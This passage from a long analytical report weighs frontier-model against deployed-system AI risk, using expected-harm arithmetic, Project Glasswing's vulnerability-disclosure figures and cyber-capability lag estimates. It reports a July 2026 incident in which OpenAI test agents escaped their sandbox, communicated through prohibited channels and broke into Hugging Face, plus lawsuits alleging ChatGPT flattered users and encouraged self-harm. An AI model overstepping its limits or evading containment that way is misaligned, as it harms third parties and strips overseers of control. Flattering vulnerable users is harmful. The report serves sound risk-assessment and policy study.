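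A reader needs to know the exact model, test date and settings to judge what a study can support. The reader can then compare the model with the frontier on that date and, separately, with the system the hospital or bank in question uses. How quickly the result goes out of date also depends on the kind of finding. The table adapts a classification that Iacono proposes but hasn't tested.

| What the study found | Example | What can make it out of date |
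|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Share of diagnoses it gets right | A more capable model |
| How a product behaves | Refusals, cost, use of tools | A new version, setting or filter |
| How a model goes wrong | Typical errors, sensitivity to phrasing | A new model, though the pattern may outlast the score |
| How people respond | Trust, learning, changes to work routines | A product different enough to change how people use it |

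The Oxford study belongs in more than one row because its figures for how often people got bad advice may have changed with the next model, while its finding about how people ask for help may still hold years later.

### Reporting that would help

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and treat three items as essential: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper's claims concern the frontier, deployed systems or one tier of model. They estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences. Under their rules, a paper on GPT-5.4 mini can claim to describe deployed systems but not the frontier. A reader would still need evidence that someone deploys that model for the task.

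The checklist's three essential items don't include the test date, although missing dates cause much of the uncertainty in the researchers' own results. A separate version of the checklist makes the date essential, and the researchers haven't yet reconciled the two.

Iacono suggests that researchers also add a note when a journal accepts their paper, listing the models released since the test and the conclusions those models might affect. For important claims, researchers would choose a small set of difficult cases in advance, rerun them on a newer model, and keep the original results. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Nobody has checked how well a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

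Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose designing trials around a task, such as helping doctors reach a diagnosis, and replacing the model as better ones appear. A trial would then remain useful after its first model was gone. But each model would be tested with fewer patients, and if results improved halfway through, researchers would have to work out whether the new model was responsible.

Organisations can test models faster when they have the staff and access. AISI published its cyber results for GLM-5.2 the month after the model's release. Developers publish test results for their own models on release day. But Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are still needed because the only checks on AI development are internal to the companies.

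## Which risks arise at the frontier and which in widespread use

An assessor can have current evidence about a model and still not know whether that model deserves the attention. To choose between the newest model and the systems people already use, it helps to estimate how much harm each might do. The usual measure is expected harm, which is the average loss over many imagined repetitions of the same year:

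expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity

A "use" can be a request, a user or a system running for a year, as long as the probability refers to the same unit. The table compares two invented cases.

| | One frontier system | A product with a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 for each user |
| Severity | $1 trillion | $100,000 |
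| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected incidents per year | 0.001 | 10,000 |

The expected harm is the same, but only the product causes countable incidents. This affects how much an assessor can learn about each risk and which remedies will work.

### Learning from incidents

If the product's incidents are independent of each other, chance will usually change the yearly count by only about 100, so researchers can estimate the rate to within about 2%. If the developer cuts the rate by a tenth, about a month of records should be enough to show the drop.

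The frontier system will probably do no harm for decades, even if its yearly risk is estimated at 1 in 1,000 and is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without harm is 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without harm, give the lower one a probability of only 52%.

The frontier estimate therefore depends almost entirely on judgement. An expert who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 gets an expected harm of $10 billion, while one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 gets $10 million. Much of the disagreement about where assessors should look stems from disagreement about this probability.

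Counting incidents helps only when people can tell what caused them. If a million of a product's users would have suffered the same harm without it, an extra 10,000 cases is a 1% rise, which a change in reporting could also produce. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product and the company's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm feeds do.

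Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why unsafe self-driving companies have suffered in the market. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader in safety. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes, though they compare only four companies.

Other harms from widespread use don't occur as separate incidents, so nobody can file incident reports about them. Narayanan and Kapoor list growing inequality, mass surveillance and the loss of trust between people. They consider such risks far more important than catastrophes if AI develops as earlier technologies did.

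### Choosing a remedy

Someone who loses $100,000 can sue, and a large company can afford $1 billion a year in damages. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Meta also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

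Few if any developers could pay for a trillion-dollar harm. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability in the example is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Measures against such a risk have to work before the harm occurs, for instance by requiring tests, isolating the system or delaying its use.

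Two risks with equal expected harm may still deserve different priority. A trillion-dollar disaster could bring down the insurers, hospitals and courts that would otherwise help its victims recover, which is a reason to give it extra weight. But the product's harms are certain every year, and they may fall on the people least able to bear them.

### Four times at which risks arise

Real risks are harder to sort than the two invented ones, because the same model can do harm in different ways as it spreads.

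| When the risk arises | What creates it | Example | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A developer runs a new model in-house | OpenAI's July 2026 incident | Mostly what the developer chooses to share |
| On first release | Many people use the model in ways its developer didn't test | Early failures of Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Complaints and reports of misuse |
| When many actors can match the ability | Careless or hostile actors obtain it | Attackers using an open-weight model to break into networks | Tests of open-weight models, and attacks |
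| In mass or high-stakes use | Many people rely on a system, or it affects serious decisions | Harms alleged in the state lawsuits over ChatGPT | Incidents, if someone can establish the cause |

### Before release: OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they gained it, exchanged messages through prohibited channels, and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were largely looking for answers to the test.

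Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves for customers.

OpenAI first called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026), then a "warning shot" in its August account. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

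These facts come from the two companies involved. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its claims about the company's conduct are still allegations. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments inadequately and misleading the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

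If the figure of 80 is right, frontier risks produce near misses that can be counted. If all 80 incidents were comparable and only the July one did serious damage outside the company, the best estimate would be that one loss of control in 80 ends that badly, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 7%. That range is very wide, but it is much better than no evidence. OpenAI said in October that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident, so the other cases may not be comparable.

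Outsiders can learn from near misses only if developers share the details, and California alleges that OpenAI refused to do so. According to the state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks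 or months, which is slow compared with a product recall. But when serious incidents are rare, researchers may learn more from studying one closely than from waiting years for others.

Some existing remedies fit this kind of risk poorly, and the penalties California seeks are an example. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be far larger. The state also wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, which could matter more than the money because they would apply before the next incident.

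### On release, and as others catch up

Releasing a model exposes it to far more people than any developer can employ as testers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected people to keep talking to it for more than a few turns. Little was at stake in that case, but developers can miss dangerous abilities in the same way. Pilz and colleagues warn that some may become apparent only after a model is widely available, including to people who want to misuse it.

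The risk changes again when other developers can match the model. If 50 developers each run a system with the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster from the first example, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% a year. If ten of them are careless enough to have a 1-in-100 chance each, the total chance rises to 13%, and those ten account for about 70% of the expected harm. We would learn very little about this total by assessing the most careful developer. These figures are correct only if nobody has used the intervening time to make the disaster less likely or less severe.

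### Mass use: the state lawsuits over ChatGPT

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, says the company knowingly released and marketed the product to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The state's claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida wants civil penalties and a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

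Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) names them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

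OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The states still have to prove their claims. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

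If ChatGPT does cause such harms, even a low rate would affect many people. One serious case a year for every million of its 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 1,200 cases a year. But in a group that large, many people will have a crisis each year whatever software they use, and some will have talked to ChatGPT beforehand. A list of terrible conversations therefore can't establish how much harm ChatGPT causes overall, although it may help show what happened to a particular person.

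Researchers could compare how often teenagers came to harm before and after the August change, using adults, whose version didn't get the new protections, to account for other trends. OpenAI could make a stronger comparison possible by introducing its next safeguard to randomly chosen groups at different times. Researchers couldn't run a similar trial on a disaster expected once in a thousand years.

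The lawsuits address frontier and mass-use risks together. Several also cite the July agents, and Idaho's complaint mentions both lost loved ones and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

### Failures that many users share

The product in the first example harms a predictable number of people each year because its failures are independent. Failures may not be independent when everyone uses the same model. Suppose the product works perfectly except for a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty update harms 1% of its billion users. Each user still faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and the expected harm is still $1 billion a year. But all the harm would now occur in a single trillion-dollar disaster, and years without one would provide almost no evidence of how likely it is.

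A widely used product can therefore be as hard to assess as a frontier system, even if its model is old and cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. They think it is a bigger problem for one company to have that much control than for such an accident to be possible.

A milder failure of this kind has already happened. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent fantasies for hours. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* uses the case to question whether companies are too cautious to adopt untested AI. Grok's developer took it down briefly and then restored it, and people went back to asking it factual questions. Because the developer controlled Grok centrally, the error spread at once, but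 the developer could also stop it within hours.

Dividing users among different models limits the damage from any one failure. If ten unrelated models each had 100 million users and the same 1-in-1,000 risk, a failure would be about ten times as likely but would cost $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, so the expected harm would be unchanged. The benefit disappears if the models share a flaw, for example because they learned from the same data.

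### The case for following the frontier

Pilz and colleagues apply their model of falling training costs to dangerous abilities. They expect most of these to require very high performance, so the biggest investors will usually encounter them first. A government can therefore examine a handful of companies to learn what thousands may be able to do later. Large companies can also run more copies of a model at once, which increases the damage the model could do if something went wrong.

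Surveys of deployed systems cannot provide early warning of a new ability, because they cover only what people already use. If preparing for an ability takes a year and other developers match it in six months, waiting until the ability is widespread means starting much too late.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that if the worst risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale use, then overseeing the biggest investors deals with those risks "at least for a time". They give an important exception: tools similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help someone develop a biological weapon, and an assessor who watched only the largest training runs would miss them. AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

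The July incident fits the argument by Pilz and colleagues. It happened at one of the largest investors, with a model that no customer had used, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become as capable soon. But the harm occurred during a test for dangerous abilities, the kind of test that Pilz and colleagues want developers to run, so an assessor needs to examine how a developer contains its models as well as what they can do.

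The allegations about ChatGPT fit the argument much less well. A chatbot doesn't need record computing power to agree with someone's delusions, and a test of whether a model can hack a network won't reveal whether it agrees with delusions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model's abilities are a poor guide to misuse, because harm depends on context. To send someone a convincing fraudulent email, an attacker may have a model summarise the victim's public posts and write a friendly message. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The harmful plan is in the attacker's own software, which neither the model nor its testers can access. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

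This argument is strong for abilities that have many ordinary uses, but weaker for abilities that have few innocent uses, or when the danger comes from what the model does without any user's instructions, as in July.

### The case for following the installed base

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects on society, and that both the benefits and the risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They argue that because institutions can step in at many points along this chain, institutions should worry less about how quickly abilities improve and concentrate on deployment.

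They argue, in part, that organisations filter out badly behaved systems before giving them power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A system would have to behave well in many small jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one.

They also call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements resolved the question. They consider the risk of nuclear war different because more measurement won't reveal what future leaders will decide.

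A speculative risk can still have a large expected harm. If there is a 90% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster is impossible and a 10% chance that its yearly probability is 1 in 100, the average probability is 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm is again $1 billion a year. Whether a risk is speculative matters more for deciding what to do, because research could show that the danger isn't real, which would save the cost of guarding against it, or that it is ten times the average estimate.

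*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the asteroid comparison and places AI closer to nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of deployment choices, on misuse and on how systems interact. Both comparisons are partly right. Experiments can test whether a particular model leaves its sandbox, but can't predict who will run its successors or how carefully.

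The claim that risks arise in deployment is consistent with the July incident only if "deployment" includes a developer's internal use of its own models. No customer was using the research model, but OpenAI was running hundreds of agents on its own computers, with an unintended route to the internet. OpenAI afterwards announced extra isolation, tighter internet restrictions and monitoring, which are the kind of controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It also put more work into training models not to behave this way, which they regard as a weaker defence.

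The incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations quickly stop systems that misbehave. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the company began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later, after a separate security alert. It eventually did much of what the pair would expect, including isolating the research model's parameters and delaying some training, but by then the agents had broken into another company.

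If the states prove their claims about ChatGPT, those cases will support the view that harm depends on how people use AI. They would also make the slow pace of high-stakes adoption less reassuring, since a hospital may spend years approving a diagnostic tool while its patients already ask a chatbot about their symptoms. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that most observers did not foresee the harms of overly agreeable chatbots, while widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not materialised by 2025. They see this as a reason to prepare to respond to harms nobody has predicted, which requires monitoring systems in use.

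### Misuse doesn't need mass adoption

Slow adoption by institutions offers little protection if a few quick or reckless adopters can do most of the damage. AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, such as courts and hospitals, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. That figure counts any use, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot changed a decision.

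AI developers are the most important early adopters in its account. They face little regulation and can use a model before anyone else. OpenAI's researchers already use far more AI than the staff of a typical company, and the July incident happened on their systems. An assessor interested in deployment therefore has a reason to start with developers, who use the newest AI very heavily.

Attackers can also adopt new models quickly, because they can skip the testing, training and liability questions that slow down a bank, and they don't mind if most attempts fail. If 200 criminal groups used a new model and no other organisation did, any survey of AI adoption would still show a rate of zero.

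*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the same objection, and its most concrete example is biological weapons. AI could increase the danger just by reducing the skill someone needs to design and make a pathogen, without acting on its own or spreading through the economy, and one successful attack might be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers still have to act in the physical world, where others can stop them. They would focus on screening orders for the materials someone needs to make a weapon.

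Both arguments can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker must design a pathogen, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, with a 10% chance of success at each step. The attempt succeeds one time in 1,000. If an AI model makes the design step certain to succeed, the chance rises to 1 in 100. If screening then cuts the chance of obtaining the materials from 10% to 1%, the overall chance falls back to 1 in 1,000. But the screening has to be in place by the time the attacker gets the model, and how quickly banks adopt AI doesn't affect that date.

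The slow-adoption evidence is therefore relevant to accidents in banks, hospitals and courts, but much less relevant to deliberate misuse. For misuse, an assessor needs to know when the first capable attackers can get the ability and how many obstacles outside the model they would still face. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their conclusions don't cover one of the areas where a few actors could do the most harm.

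### When each should guide assessment

Risk assessment should focus on frontier models when a harm depends on an ability that only they have, when a single failure could do damage that nobody could repair or pay for, or when preparing for an ability takes longer than other developers need to match it. These conditions cover models that can break into well-defended networks or evade a developer's controls. Assessment has to begin while the developer is still running the model in-house, and it should cover the safeguards used there, which may be weaker than those customers get.

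Risk assessment should be based on the systems already in use when ordinary models, or even old predictive formulas, can do the harm, and when the outcome depends mostly on who uses a system and how. Examples include a chatbot's effect on teenagers, a hospital tool that misses sepsis and a bank's wrongful refusals. Incident records, audits and trials can measure these dangers, while better scores on frontier tests are weak evidence about them. Where causes are hard to establish, someone has to plan the measurement before the product spreads, because afterwards there may be no comparable group of people who don't use it.

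An assessor concerned with failures that many users share should begin with the models that the most people or the most important systems depend on, however capable those models are. For small specialised models in fields such as biology, the assessor should begin with the dangerous task and look for any model that helps with it, because training budgets and user numbers can't be used to identify such models.

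Assessors may need to change their focus within a year as an ability spreads. When only one developer has a model that can break into company networks, the most urgent thing to check is how well the developer contains it. Once open-weight models can do the same, that developer's precautions no longer limit who can attack, and assessors will learn more by testing whether hospitals and banks can withstand such attacks.

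## Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

Assessing a frontier model can protect people who will never use one. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into hospital networks, so it lets the makers of hospital software use the model before anyone else. They fix the flaws it finds, and hospitals install the fixes. If this happens before attackers get a similar model, they will find fewer ways in. Anthropic tried this approach on a large scale in 2026.

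### Preparing for an ability that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes controlling an AI ability from adapting to it. Developers and governments control an ability when they train models to refuse certain requests or limit who can use them. Adaptation means reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. Control becomes harder as training gets cheaper, because regulators would have to supervise more small developers. Control also blocks harmless uses.

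Adaptation can interrupt the harm at several points. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, so fewer emails arrive. It can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, so deceiving one employee isn't enough. It can also leave misleading documents on its servers, which makes stolen files less useful. Bernardi and colleagues call these three measures avoidance, defence and remedy.

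In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It is the period between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. In AISI's cyber tests, this period was four to seven months.

Toner relies on this gap because she doubts that anyone can stop a fixed ability from spreading. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But to keep anyone from getting a model that can help a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because the cost of building one keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in any large plot of land are enough and inspectors have to watch every landowner.

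She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when the ability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping a new model private at first. Researchers can spot the ability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Some developers already run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

### How much defenders can fix in time

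A simple formula shows how the delays add up:

share still exposed = 2^(−(L − a − d)/h)

*L* is the number of months before attackers can use the ability without the developer's safeguards. Defenders wait *a* months for access to the model and spend *d* months finding and reporting flaws. They then fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months.

With a half-life of three months and no delays, 40% of systems are still exposed after four months and 20% after seven. The table shows the same calculation with the half-lives that Qualys and Verizon measured, and then with defenders losing two months to late access or slow discovery.

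| Half-life | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 4-month lag, 2 months lost | 7-month lag, 2 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.5 days (Qualys) | 6% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 55 days (Verizon) | 22% | 7% | 46% | 15% |
| 3 months (assumed) | 40% | 20% | 63% | 31% |

The formula underestimates how long slow organisations take to fix flaws. In Verizon's data, about 8% of flaws were still open after a year, so more than 7% must have been open after seven months.

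The measured half-lives also mostly cover the time organisations take to install a patch that already exists. When a model finds a new flaw, someone has to write the patch first. If writing patches has a half-life of three months and installing them has a half-life of 55 days, 67% of systems are still exposed after four months and 40% after seven.

Even when only a low percentage of flaws remain open, an attacker can have plenty to choose from. If a hospital starts with ten flaws and each independently has a 20% chance of still being open, there is an 89% chance that at least one is open.

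Attackers may also get the ability sooner than defenders expect. They could steal a model's weights or find a way around a closed model's safeguards. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

### What Project Glasswing fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. It withheld the model from the public, saying that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

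Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access, many of them in power, water and health care. They were eight weeks behind the first group, or half of a four-month interval. A hospital doesn't always need its own access, since its software supplier can find and fix flaws for every customer, but the hospital still has to install the fixes. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access, as Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

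The first partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies can also quickly repair code they own. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

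Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which leaves out the slowest repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

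Anthropic publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

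Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At those rates, the backlog keeps growing however long the lag is, so maintainers need more help as well as more time. An even larger number of possible flaws are waiting to be reported. Claude models had flagged 37,966 by November, and Anthropic says reporting them is slow mainly because people need to check them.

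The totals also give a rough half-life for writing patches. Even if every patch after 22 May fixed a flaw that Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers fixed only 532 of 1,499 flaws, or 35%, in 5.4 months. That implies a half-life of at least 8.5 months. At that speed, 72% of flaws would remain unpatched after four months and 57% after seven. Users would also need time to install the patches.

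The true half-life may be shorter, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of its reports are wrong. By May, it had sent 1,129 reports that nobody had independently checked. If half of those were wrong, the minimum half-life would fall to about 4.4 months, which is still longer than the three months assumed in the table.

Critics doubt that Glasswing has achieved much. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. Patrick Garrity found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws in the top two severity levels, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that high.

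Garrity works for the security company VulnCheck, which keeps its own count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and reports that attackers have exploited two. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have repaired them in time. VulnCheck also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, about a third of the number on the dashboard.

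From January 2027, Anthropic plans to disclose high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The usual limit has been 90 days. The shorter deadline may make maintainers work faster without giving them more staff.

### How soon comparable models appeared

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Some of the abilities spread sooner. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Glasswing began. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the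 same attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

Kimi K3 was still well behind the frontier. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

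The date an open-weight model catches up depends on how reliable it has to be. Attackers can try repeatedly, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help less against a company that notices the first few.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, and his account implies that it did so roughly five months after Glasswing began. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, which would instead put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from slightly before Mythos Preview. Either way, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

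Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. He wrote this before "Black October", a flood of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software. He still largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and thinks "fine" may understate the disruption and expense.

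The calm that Lambert first observed is weak evidence about the effects of an April release, because it followed months of repairs by large software companies. The October announcements don't show that Glasswing failed, since a flaw has to become known before anyone can fix it. Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computers of visitors using Firefox. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, which evidently didn't protect Firefox users from every such attack. But a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the site.

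Frontier models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Defenders now have to prepare for this ability while maintainers are still dealing with thousands of reports from the last round.

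### Restricting access or building resilience

Anthropic voluntarily kept Mythos Preview from the public. Whether governments should force developers to restrict dangerous models is more controversial. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change jobs slowly, but he is much more worried about its use in hacking and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor describe him as arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling some products.

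Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation, the attempt to keep an ability from spreading, is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear inspectors could control enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. A government serious about stopping them would have to license models, restrict open weights, and perhaps even limit researchers' travel. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could then defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

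Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward experts who report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that free automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

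This precedent is less reassuring about attacks than about finding flaws. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Glasswing also suggests that finding more flaws doesn't help defenders much when too few people are available to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition won't be smooth and that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to work together, which the US government does badly.

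The two approaches overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Toner supports limited delays but opposes indefinite efforts to keep an ability from spreading. She notes that some advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides disagree mainly about restrictions that last much longer or give governments broad power over what developers can publish.

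The case for a longer delay is strongest where defence is slow, because each month of delay prevents the attacks that would have happened in that month. After a seven-month lag, about 20% of targets are still exposed if the number exposed halves every three months, but 92% are if it halves every five years. All else being equal, an extra month's delay is therefore worth more than four times as much in the slower case.

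Biology may be such a case. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers, but protecting people from a new disease can require a vaccine that researchers have to develop, test and manufacture. Toner suggests drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Stockpiling could start at once, while new drugs usually take years.

A delay is more valuable when defences take a long time to build, but that doesn't make it easier to enforce. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that methods copied from nuclear arms control are no longer enough, because capable models can run on local hardware, where nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor favour screening synthetic DNA orders, which could be in place sooner than a new vaccine because it requires suppliers to make changes, whereas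 a vaccine has to protect the whole population.

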